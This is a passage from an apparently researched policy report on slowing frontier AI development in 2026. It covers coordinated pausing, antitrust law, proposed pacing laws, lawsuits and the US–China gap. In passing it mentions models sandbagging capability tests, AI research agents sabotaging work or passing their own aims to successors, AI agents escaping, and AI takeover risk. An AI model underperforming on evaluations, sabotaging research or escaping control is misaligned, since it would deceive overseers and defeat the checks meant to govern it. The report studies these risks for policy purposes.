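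The one stronger piece of evidence is Anthropic's stock-market filing of 26 October. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month", and listed this among the risks to its business. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so even Tech Trenches believes that something in the schedule changed. Outsiders still cannot measure the delay from the filing.

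The blog's author also notes that the timing suited Anthropic well. The company listed its shares on 19 November and announced the delay eleven days later. The shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, though this may have had nothing to do with the announcement, because index funds had to buy the stock that day. Still, investors evidently did not see a six-week delay as a serious cost. That is encouraging for people who want more such delays, but it makes this one weaker evidence that Anthropic made a sacrifice.

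OpenAI's pauses are no easier to check. Hugging Face could confirm the break-in, but outsiders could not see which training runs OpenAI stopped or when it restarted them.

Both companies partly accept the criticism. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he wants outside testing and legal limits. OpenAI complained that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. It has begun publishing its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a step towards a shared measure of progress. Outsiders could use the figures to follow how capable OpenAI's models are, but could not tell from them why any slowdown had happened.

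### Pausing together after a failed test

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI described a way to share the cost of a pause before any of this happened. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed in 2023 that one company's failed test should stop similar work at all of them. The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
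2. If a model fails, its developer pauses training and release of that model and similar ones.
3. The other developers hear of the result and pause similar work too.
4. The developer isolates the model, investigates it and adds safeguards, with outside help where useful.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet a safety threshold.

During the pause, the companies would also restrict access to similar models already on sale and stop publishing related research. Because the pause would apply to all of them, a company would not fall behind its rivals by reporting a danger it found. The companies would also have a reason to help each other pass the tests, for instance by sharing safety research.

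Alaga and Schuett consider four ways to make developers take part in testing and pausing. Public pressure alone would be the easiest to arrange but the least reliable. A contract could impose penalties, but a company might prefer to pay them and carry on. The companies could all hire the same auditor, who would test every model, announce failures and decide when work may resume. Alaga and Schuett think this comes close to the best balance between usefulness and realism. Eventually, they want governments to require testing and pausing by law.

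Alaga and Schuett do not say how dangerous a result must be to trigger a pause under their scheme, or how similar two models must be for a pause to cover both. A company that is behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up, and the leader might trigger one to hold back its rivals.

OpenAI's Astra shows why these definitions matter. When OpenAI reported on 7 August that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the model, it tightened its controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet them. This was close to the second step, but no agreement required the third, and xAI released Grok 4.6 five days later, according to 9to5Mac. Under a coordinated scheme, an auditor would first have had to decide whether Grok 4.6 was similar enough to Astra to hold back.

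### The antitrust obstacle

A company may pause on its own without breaking competition law, but an agreement between rivals to pause could break it. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the European Union has a similar rule. A promise between rivals to release fewer or weaker products looks like an agreement to restrict output.

Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei requested an antitrust waiver in September that would let rivals discuss joint limits on pace, and that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported versions of the idea within hours. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by early October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption.

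Officials have been sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning that the rules could protect the leading companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier company with a concern, and his department is reportedly considering new guidance. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, which reports both men's remarks, cites a 2014 policy that allows companies to share technical information about cyber threats. The same approach could apply to dangerous flaws in AI models, but not clearly to an agreement on release dates or the speed of development.

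Antitrust lawyers disagree about how far existing law allows a joint slowdown. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have hurt their case by talking about slowing down. He would have preferred that they agree on safety protocols and treat delayed releases as a side effect. Clubic, which quotes them both, also notes that the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars for agreeing not to clean up emissions beyond what the law required.

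In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar safety argument from an association of engineers, which claimed that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. The Court refused to weigh safety against the loss of competition. One of the experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites that case as a reason to doubt that agencies can balance safety and competition for AI. In November, most of the experts opposed an antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance or quick answers from the agencies on specific plans.

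Alaga and Schuett suggest that rivals could avoid direct discussions by having an auditor relay test results. This would help but might not be enough, because American courts have sometimes treated parallel contracts with one middleman as a single agreement, as they did when book publishers signed similar e-book deals with Apple. A shared auditor who only reports failed tests would be safer than one who tells every company when to stop.

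Agency guidance also cannot stop a private lawsuit. In September a suit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Musk company behind Grok, of illegally agreeing to slow AI down, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). Similar public statements alone do not prove an agreement, but a signed pact to pause would be much better evidence of one. Companies that want to slow down together therefore have good reason to ask a government to order the slowdown.

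## What would a law that limits the pace do, and could it pass?

A government that orders a slowdown has to decide what companies must do less of, and someone has to check that they comply. In early August 2026, a week after the employees' statement on pacing, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* described four rules that the US government could impose on American companies. The group's forecasters drew up the rules in about a week and call them tentative. All four would lengthen takeoff, which at full speed lasts 18 months in the group's example.

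The team is confident that strict limits should apply once AI can fully automate coding. Members' median estimates for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strict limits would help today, but all of them want the government to try mild ones now.

### A temporary ban on improving models

Under the simplest rule, a frontier company could use its compute only for inference for outside customers. Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. The company could keep selling its existing models, but it would have no chips for training or experiments, and any that customers did not need would sit idle. An inspector would mainly have to look for large jobs that no customer had ordered.

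Companies that saw the ban coming could generate training data in advance and store it. They could also keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply. Neither would produce a new frontier model during the ban, so takeoff would lengthen by nearly the length of the ban. The AI Futures Project regards the ban as a stopgap until the government is ready to enforce something more flexible.

### Minimum shares for customers and published safety research

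Another rule would let capability research continue on a small part of each company's chips. At least 70% of compute would have to serve outside customers and at least 25% go to published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with as much access as a privileged employee would check how the company used its chips. If the penalties were harsh enough, interviews with whistleblowers might be sufficient.

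A company could try to disguise research as customer work. It could have an outside firm generate training data with its models and then buy the data back, or train on the records of what customers did. The AI Futures Project would ban both. Safety research is harder to police, because most of it also teaches researchers something about making models better. Companies would therefore have to publish it, so that a company that used the safety research chips for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the results with every competitor.

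But a company that has to publish everything will not test safety methods on its real code, and tests on other code may not apply to its real models. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a 5% share, letting auditors approve some omissions, and raising the share to 25% once the research seems useful.

The group assumed in its modelling that published safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. It found that most of the extra time would come at fairly low capability levels. An accelerating takeoff is at those levels for most of its duration, so slowing every stage by the same factor adds little time near the end, when the danger is greatest. In Li Gan's model, cutting capability research from half of compute to about a tenth adds roughly ten months to takeoff.

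A fixed percentage also becomes a weaker limit as a company's compute grows. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a tenth of the company's total after 21 months will equal half of its total today. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the government to test the companies' internal models and adjust the percentages. A company might train its models to do badly on those tests. Auditors could look for signs of such training, or train a suspect model on the tested tasks to see what it can really do.

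### Older models only

The AI Futures Project's alternative to minimum shares would let companies use a model to help with AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier.

The effect would depend on how fast models were improving. If their usefulness to researchers doubled every 18 months, a nine-month-old model would be about 70% as useful as the newest one. If it doubled every three months, the old model would be an eighth as useful. Compared with minimum shares, the rule would allow faster progress at low capability levels and slow it more at high ones. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development can support the rule too, because if they are right, it would barely slow development. The rule would also delay the point at which a model doing AI research could sabotage the work or pass its own aims on to its successor.

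Auditors would have to decide whether what a model was doing counted as AI research. Exemptions for testing and safety work would be useful, but companies could use them to hide other research. A reader of the AI Futures Project pointed out in a comment that it is hard to say when training ends. A company could declare a model finished, then keep improving it through what it called updates while it waited nine months.

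### A cap on risk

The AI Futures Project's ideal law would limit the danger directly. Several outside assessors, each with employee-level access, would estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming months would lead to an existential catastrophe. The government would average their estimates and require every company to stay below a limit, for example 1% a month.

That figure comes from an example in which a full-speed takeoff carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over, and in which the United States could lower the chance to about 40% while staying ahead of China. If three companies share the risk evenly over 18 months, a 75% total works out to about 2.5% per company per month, and a 40% total to just under 1%. A longer takeoff needs a lower cap to keep the total the same. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 30 months, the total would reach 60%, so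 keeping it at 40% would require a cap of about 0.6%.

The cap is very loose by the standards of other industries. The AI Futures Project points out that US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. But the group thinks even 1% a month might be extremely difficult to achieve.

A risk cap would have no fixed effect on the length of takeoff, since it would slow a company only when assessors thought its work too dangerous. A company with good evidence of safety could move faster. The cap would also give companies a reason to choose methods that were less efficient but easier to monitor, because these would lower their estimated risk. But nobody has shown that assessors can reliably estimate this risk as a probability. METR's outside review of frontier companies gives no numerical risk estimates. Companies would also press their assessors for low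 estimates.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei published his own outline for a law on 30 November. In June he had already asked for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The November version would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, an article in Spanish, summarises its five parts:

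1. **Risk assessments.** A company would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would report serious incidents.
2. **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block the training, internal use or release of any that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to host such evaluators, on the model of bank supervision.
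4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** For 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop the next ones, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. **Pacing.** Regulators would block models that passed set capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. By the arithmetic used for Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay progress by 10 to 15 days if each model makes research 20% faster than the last, and by 30 to 45 days if each doubles the speed. A nine-month wait would be much stricter. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Andrew Yoon of the AI safety non-profit CivAI says nothing in the plan would stop progress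 from accelerating dramatically.

The capability thresholds could cause a longer delay, but Amodei leaves it to an agency to set them. He prefers thresholds to limits on compute, which makes sense if better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that nobody knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers. They fear that companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". The same criticism applies to their own organisation's cap on risk.

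Zvi Mowshowitz supports risk reports and audits but expects companies to game them. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53, California's AI safety law, while keeping a separate policy for its own use. He also says that, to protect their trade secrets, companies have not let embedded evaluators see everything an employee can.

### Thresholds measured by perplexity

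Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and its perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to the words that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words, so lower is better.

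OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", but concedes that regulators would also need other evaluations and some judgement in applying the standards. A score depends on the test text and on how the model divides words into pieces, so companies would have to agree on both, and keep the text secret so that no company could train on it. A company could also make its model predict worse on purpose to stay within the legal limit.

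Perplexity also mainly reflects what a model learns in pretraining. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a threshold based on perplexity alone could miss the abilities that worried OpenAI about Astra. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argues more broadly in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still prefers pacing to a pause.

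Diario TI notes that OpenAI relies on standards agreed between companies and gives government no specific role. Without a law to support them, such standards could raise the antitrust problem.

### Entrenched companies and powerful officials

Critics of Amodei's plan worry about who would write and enforce the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, complains that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects companies with large legal teams to write rules that keep new competitors out. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, argues that the outside auditors would come from safety organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

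One reply is that small companies would be exempt, which helps a startup like Argil but not a company about to catch up with the leaders. But a waiting period that applied only to models ahead of everyone else's would hold back the leader and help the others catch up. The government could also vet and assign the auditors so that companies could not choose their own. This would take time because METR has most of the experience, so the complaint about a small circle of auditors is partly justified for now.

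The AI Futures Project also worries that, under a cap on risk, an official could punish a disliked company through a harsh assessment, and nobody could prove that the judgement was biased. Minimum shares of compute would apply to every company equally, and an auditor who ignored a violation would be easier to catch. A government that wants to target the danger precisely therefore has to give its officials more discretion.

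In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its harms, and they oppose any new regulator that is likely to be misused. The institute would have the government define in advance when automated AI research becomes dangerous. Companies would have to move compute and staff to safety work or to serving users only if research crossed that line. This would do little harm if the danger never came, but it requires a threshold that people can measure and agree on beforehand.

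### Acting without a new law

The AI Futures Project believes the US government could today order companies to slow down with almost no preparation. A commenter on its post replied that no existing law clearly allows this. The president might try the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but the Supreme Court has ruled 6–3 that it does not authorise peacetime tariffs. The Defense Production Act lets the government direct industry in an emergency, but it was written to increase production, not limit it. The commenter estimates that a new bill would take four to six years to produce an enforceable rule, including 12 to 24 months of public consultation.

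Other readers answered that Congress passed emergency laws within days after the September 11 attacks and at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Congress could also write a simple limit, such as a six-month ban on frontier training, directly into law and skip most of the rule-making. A cap on risk could not skip it, because someone would first have to choose the assessors and agree on their methods.

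Officials delayed the rollout of GPT-5.6 without such a law, so informal pressure can work, but it is less dependable against a company that wants to resist. Outside evaluators have the same problem, because they need the company's invitation, and the company could withdraw it just when their findings put a training run at risk.

### Bills in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled by far the strictest bill on 23 September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules and a review process in place. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". The pause has no set length, so slow rule-making alone could make it last for years.

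Their summary defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", so a court might decide that some existing models already qualify. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among those who endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. If it has not passed when the new Congress meets in January, it will lapse and the two men would have to introduce it again.

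In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a milder proposal, a draft of the Great American AI Act. Frontier developers would have to hire government-licensed auditors, who would judge whether the company was doing enough to prevent a catastrophe. The draft does not require companies to follow the auditors' advice, but Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that an aide to Trahan said the final bill would. If it does, an auditor could delay a model by demanding better safeguards first. But House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a victory before the midterm elections, and Republican leaders were sceptical of the bill.

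The draft would also give the government's AI testing centre $100 million a year. ChinaTalk mentions a figure of $10 million for the centre in September. Much of the proposed legislation depends on an institution of this kind. In a critique of the framework for federal regulation that OpenAI published in June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that some of the duties the framework lists have to come before others.

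### State laws and lobbying

In exchange for the audits, the Obernolte–Trahan draft would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Supporters want to start building federal oversight soon. Opponents fear that Congress would block state laws and replace them with weaker federal rules. California and New York already have frontier safety laws, but there is no federal one.

Amodei now says a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the rules. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI calls the essay very good but does not trust it. He says Anthropic has backed only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic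 harm was imminent.

Bullock says Anthropic seems to be saying that the draft was a mistake, which he finds implausible. One draft does not settle what the company wants, but its lobbyists' requests probably influence legislators more than an essay does. As a test, Bullock suggests that someone should write the bill Amodei describes and Anthropic should say publicly whether it supports it.

### The White House

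President Trump opposes binding limits. Speaking about superintelligence at the United Nations in September, he said, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. In June he had signed an order that lets developers share models with the government before release but does not require them to, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

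The White House Accord on Super Intelligence follows the same approach. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it. Its auditors and board committees might help expose dangerous work, but the accord gives no official the power to stop it.

### The courts

Four non-profits, including the Alliance for Secure AI and Public Citizen, are trying to get a limit through the courts, without Congress or the president. On 12 November, they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Nagle in *Just the Docs*, they want the court to bar the companies from building or deploying anything more capable than their current best models, and to bar AI from directing AI research autonomously. If a judge agreed, the limit would be stricter than any of Amodei's five principles.

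The groups argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which would make their conduct illegal under California's law against unfair business practices. They cite this year's escapes by AI agents and the executives' own warnings as evidence. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* mentions Amodei's 2025 estimate of a 25% chance of disastrous outcomes. Such statements make it awkward for the companies to deny the danger. But the judge would have to decide what "more capable" means, and whether a state consumer law is the right way to stop a whole industry.

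State governments have brought narrower cases. Florida asked a judge in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October. They want financial penalties and an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. A federal law that overrode state rules on AI development might weaken these cases, depending on its wording.

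### Voters and votes

The November elections improved the chances of passing a law, but Democrats will not have enough votes to override a veto on their own. Rob Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. If all of them supported a bill, it would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes usually required to bring contested legislation to a vote in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, which would require 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House.

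Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on pressing global problems and wants AI development to slow down, says that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He also says that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. He does not give the question wording or sample sizes, so these results are weak evidence of support for any particular law. Someone who wants safety rules may still oppose a ban on new models. This year's local votes on data centres are no better as evidence, since they were mostly not about AI safety. Wiblin ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important issue in the election.

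A limit might pass more easily as a security measure. Members of both parties don't want China to steal American models, and Wiblin suggests that Congress could make companies fix their security before they train more powerful models. This could delay training by weeks or by more than a year, depending on how strict the standard was. Supporters could also attach AI provisions, such as money for the testing centre, to the annual defence bill, which is hard for a president to veto.

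Wiblin thinks anything much stronger would require another incident at least as shocking as the attack on Hugging Face. He wants supporters to draft good laws now, because after such an incident the public may be furious and Congress may act within weeks. He expects the slogan to be "ban superintelligence", which is much closer to the Sanders–Casar bill than to anything Amodei or OpenAI has proposed.

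## Would a slowdown in the United States give China the lead?

The most common objection to pacing starts from the fact that none of these American laws would bind a Chinese developer. If American companies slowed down for longer than their lead lasts, Chinese companies would overtake them. The most capable models would then come from firms that no American inspector can visit, so the delay would not have improved safety. If AI soon speeds up its own development, a country that falls behind at the wrong moment may never catch up, and the winner would be an authoritarian state. Amodei accepts the point about the lead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes his warning that if democracies slow by more than their lead, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead".

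In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk published a detailed case for the opposite view, arguing that an American slowdown would also slow Chinese companies because they get much of their progress from American ones. On this view, the size of today's gap matters less than how it would change if the United States slowed down, which is the question tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*.

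### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI estimates that the best Chinese models trailed the leading American models by an average of seven months, using data from 2023 to December 2025. Its researchers score models on a single index built from many benchmarks. For each day, they calculate how long it had been since the leading American model was no better than that day's best Chinese model, counting scores within one point as equal. The gap was 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, and four months at its smallest.

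The scores have wide margins of error. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in December 2025, with a confidence interval of 141 to 147, so it is unclear whether it matched OpenAI's o3, which scored 146.8 and was already more than seven months old. Release dates also understate the US lead. ChinaTalk adds two months because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for a while, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

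Estimates from 2026 of China's lag in AI range from about four months to nine. The UK's AI Security Institute found Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In September Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. By late November there was talk of the gap widening to nine months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. In Mozilla's report, the best open model trailed the best closed one by three points on the firm Artificial Analysis's index. In November the best Chinese model trailed by 18 points, though Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in between.

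All of these are what scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls backward-looking gaps. They measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The question for an American slowdown is forward-looking, namely how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present position. The AI Futures Project estimates about a year if American companies stopped completely. That is longer than the backward-looking gap because Chinese companies would have no new American models or methods to learn from.

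### Where the 13 months come from

ChinaTalk takes its central numbers from the Institute for Progress. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. The institute calculates from the past relationship between compute and capability that this gap alone should put China about 13 months behind.

Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the compute ratio corresponds to a little over three months. This fits the earlier example, in which the leader's effective compute grew fifteenfold a year and would therefore take just over twelve months to grow sixteenfold.

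But Chinese models are only about seven months behind, and the institute attributes the difference mainly to distillation. In testimony to a Senate committee, Toner (2026) defines distillation as prompting one model for outputs that can serve as training data for another. Companies often do this legitimately with their own models. Anthropic accused three Chinese firms of distilling Claude without permission, through more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million interactions. It later accused Alibaba of exchanging more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

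In reinforcement learning, American models use a lot of compute to find solutions by trial and error. A developer distilling these models can train its own model on the finished solutions. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it was trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model.

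The Institute for Progress used experiments of this kind to estimate that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months. 80,000 Hours compares that to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, or two doublings, which agrees with the arithmetic. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, similarly thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. But ChinaTalk calls the evidence scarce, and it is hard to infer months of frontier progress from one small model's gain in mathematics. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* stresses that the benefit varies greatly between skills.

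ChinaTalk considers the full benefit of following somewhat larger and calls it "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. A follower can also buy last year's training data and RL tasks cheaply, and can hear which methods worked or steal those methods.

The compute ratio is just as important and no more certain. ChinaTalk uses the figure of 16 to compare the leading companies, while 80,000 Hours uses it to compare the two countries. The AI Futures Project's *Why America wins* had earlier estimated that the United States had five times China's compute. At a little over three months per doubling, a fivefold advantage would produce a lead of about seven and a half months. That would explain nearly all of the observed gap without any distillation, in which case an American slowdown would do little to slow China.

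### If American companies give up compute

Suppose a law makes American companies move part of their compute from capability research to customers or safety work, while Chinese companies change nothing. The table starts from the 16-fold ratio and shows the lead in months once the shift has had its full effect, under two assumptions about copying.

| Capability compute that US companies keep | Lead without copying | Lead if copying always gains China 6.5 months | Lead if copying always closes half the gap |
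|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Three-quarters | 11.7 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| Half | 9.8 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| A quarter | 6.5 | 0 | 3.3 |
| A tenth | 2.2 | 0 | 1.1 |

If the United States gives up half its compute, it loses between one and a half and just over three months of its lead. This loss happens once, provided American compute then grows as fast as before from the lower level. If Chinese developers close half of any gap by copying American models, their own models also arrive later, because the models they copy are delayed too.

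ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions of this type would use up a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it. That holds for moderate cuts, but the AI Futures Project's strictest allocation would leave only 5% of compute for capability research. If companies now use about half, as Gan's model assumes, that is a 90% cut, and the lead would nearly disappear. Milder safety rules would have a much smaller effect. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands made by late 2025 would reduce the American advantage by perhaps 1–2%. If that means 2% of compute, the lead would shrink by about three days.

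### If they hold finished models back

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, American companies keep training as fast as they can but test each finished model for an extra six months before releasing it. This doesn't slow progress inside the American companies, but Chinese companies have to wait six months longer to distil each model. The effect on the American lead depends on how much this delays the Chinese companies.

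| Delay to Chinese models | Gap to the best released US model | Gap to the best in-house US model |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7 months | 15 months |
| 3 months | 4 months | 12 months |
| None | 1 month | 9 months |

The table starts with Chinese models seven months behind released American models and nine months behind in-house ones. ChinaTalk estimates that drafting saves Chinese companies about six months, so it expects a result close to the top row, with the true American lead unchanged or larger. The middle row may be more realistic, because Chinese companies would keep learning from older models and doing their own research.

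Even in the bottom row, the United States keeps its in-house lead. But customers and politicians judge by released models, and a one-month gap would look like defeat. Some customers would also switch to Chinese models, which are much cheaper. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose money but doubts that Chinese rivals would get all of it. The in-house lead would disappear if someone stole the unreleased model.

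### Can American companies stop the copying?

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use software to flag suspicious requests. Anthropic also charges for requests that Claude recognises as distillation and refuses. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data harvested by 90–99%, at a possible cost of 5–7% of its revenue. At OpenAI, testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

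These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round the defences. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Hiding a model's reasoning protects its programming skills less, because customers have to see the code and the commands the model runs. About 13 million of the 16 million interactions in Anthropic's first disclosure came from MiniMax, which concentrated on programming. Programming is also the skill most useful for automating AI research.

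If the defences hold, the gap should grow towards 13 months, giving the United States more room to slow down. Anthropic thinks that stopping distillation and closing the gaps in chip controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. But if China no longer learns from American models, it will not slow down when American developers do, so each month of American delay shortens the lead by close to a month. If the defences fail, the lead stays nearer seven months, but a slowdown shortens it more gradually. Supporters of pacing therefore cannot count on both a large lead and an American slowdown that also slows China.

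### Chinese methods and Chinese chips

Cutting off American models might also push Chinese companies to invent more. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned the company's AI division from distilling other firms' models. One reported reason was to avoid trouble with Washington. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, the Chinese outlet LatePost also paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would hardly let China overtake. DeepSeek has already invented methods that make models cheaper to run, and Barnett's data suggest that many useful improvements need few chips.

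ChinaTalk replies that companies with more compute can run more experiments, and that American companies benefit from Chinese inventions too. Past breakthroughs have spread quickly in both directions. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. But the team knew it could be done, and a Chinese company at the frontier would not have that advantage. Researchers moving to China are unlikely to shift the balance between the two countries within a year or so. Qian reports that of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

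Chips are the tighter limit on China. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and that American chips will supply two-thirds of China's AI compute at the end of 2027. Huawei could put Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of this year's AI chips. Huawei's newest system links chips at less than half the speed of Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, though Huawei is catching up.

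The November rule on renting chips abroad may already be having an effect. Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. If the rule also reduces the compute available to other Chinese companies, the ratio of 16 will grow, and the United States could give up more compute and still keep the same lead.

### Stolen models

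If China stole an American model's weights, it would close the gap in capability at once, regardless of how much compute each country had, although it would still have fewer chips to run the model on. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from secure against a determined state. If the United States races ahead, China could therefore get the most dangerous capabilities shortly after American companies reach them.

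The team argues that the United States might have a larger lead at the most dangerous level if it slowed capabilities while improving security as fast as possible. This depends on the companies using the delay to improve security. Anthropic says it is using its postponed training run this way, but a law that only moved compute to customers would leave the weights as easy to steal as before.

### A slowdown that lasts for years

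The American advantage is much less reassuring over a longer period. If American capability compute stopped growing while China's grew 2.5-fold a year, the 16-fold advantage would be gone in three years. If copying helps China as much as having four times as many chips, China would in effect catch up after about a year and a half. Export controls could delay this by slowing the growth of China's compute. If it grew 1.6-fold a year, the 16-fold advantage would last nearly six years.

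The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing down alone can give the United States at most a year or so of extra time, and that a longer delay needs China's agreement. Its fallback is for the United States to speed up again if China is about to take the lead. Someone would have to notice early, because a new American training run takes weeks or months. But outsiders can only measure Chinese models after release, and Chinese companies could also start keeping their best models in-house.

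The prospect of AI improving itself makes the timing of a slowdown even riskier. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, American companies' use of AI in research may be widening their lead over China. A limit on automated research would remove that advantage. If progress became fast enough, a Chinese company that automated its research during the American slowdown could gain more in a few months than it does now in a year. Estimates based on progress since 2023 would then be unreliable.

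### The case against slowing at all, and Beijing's reply
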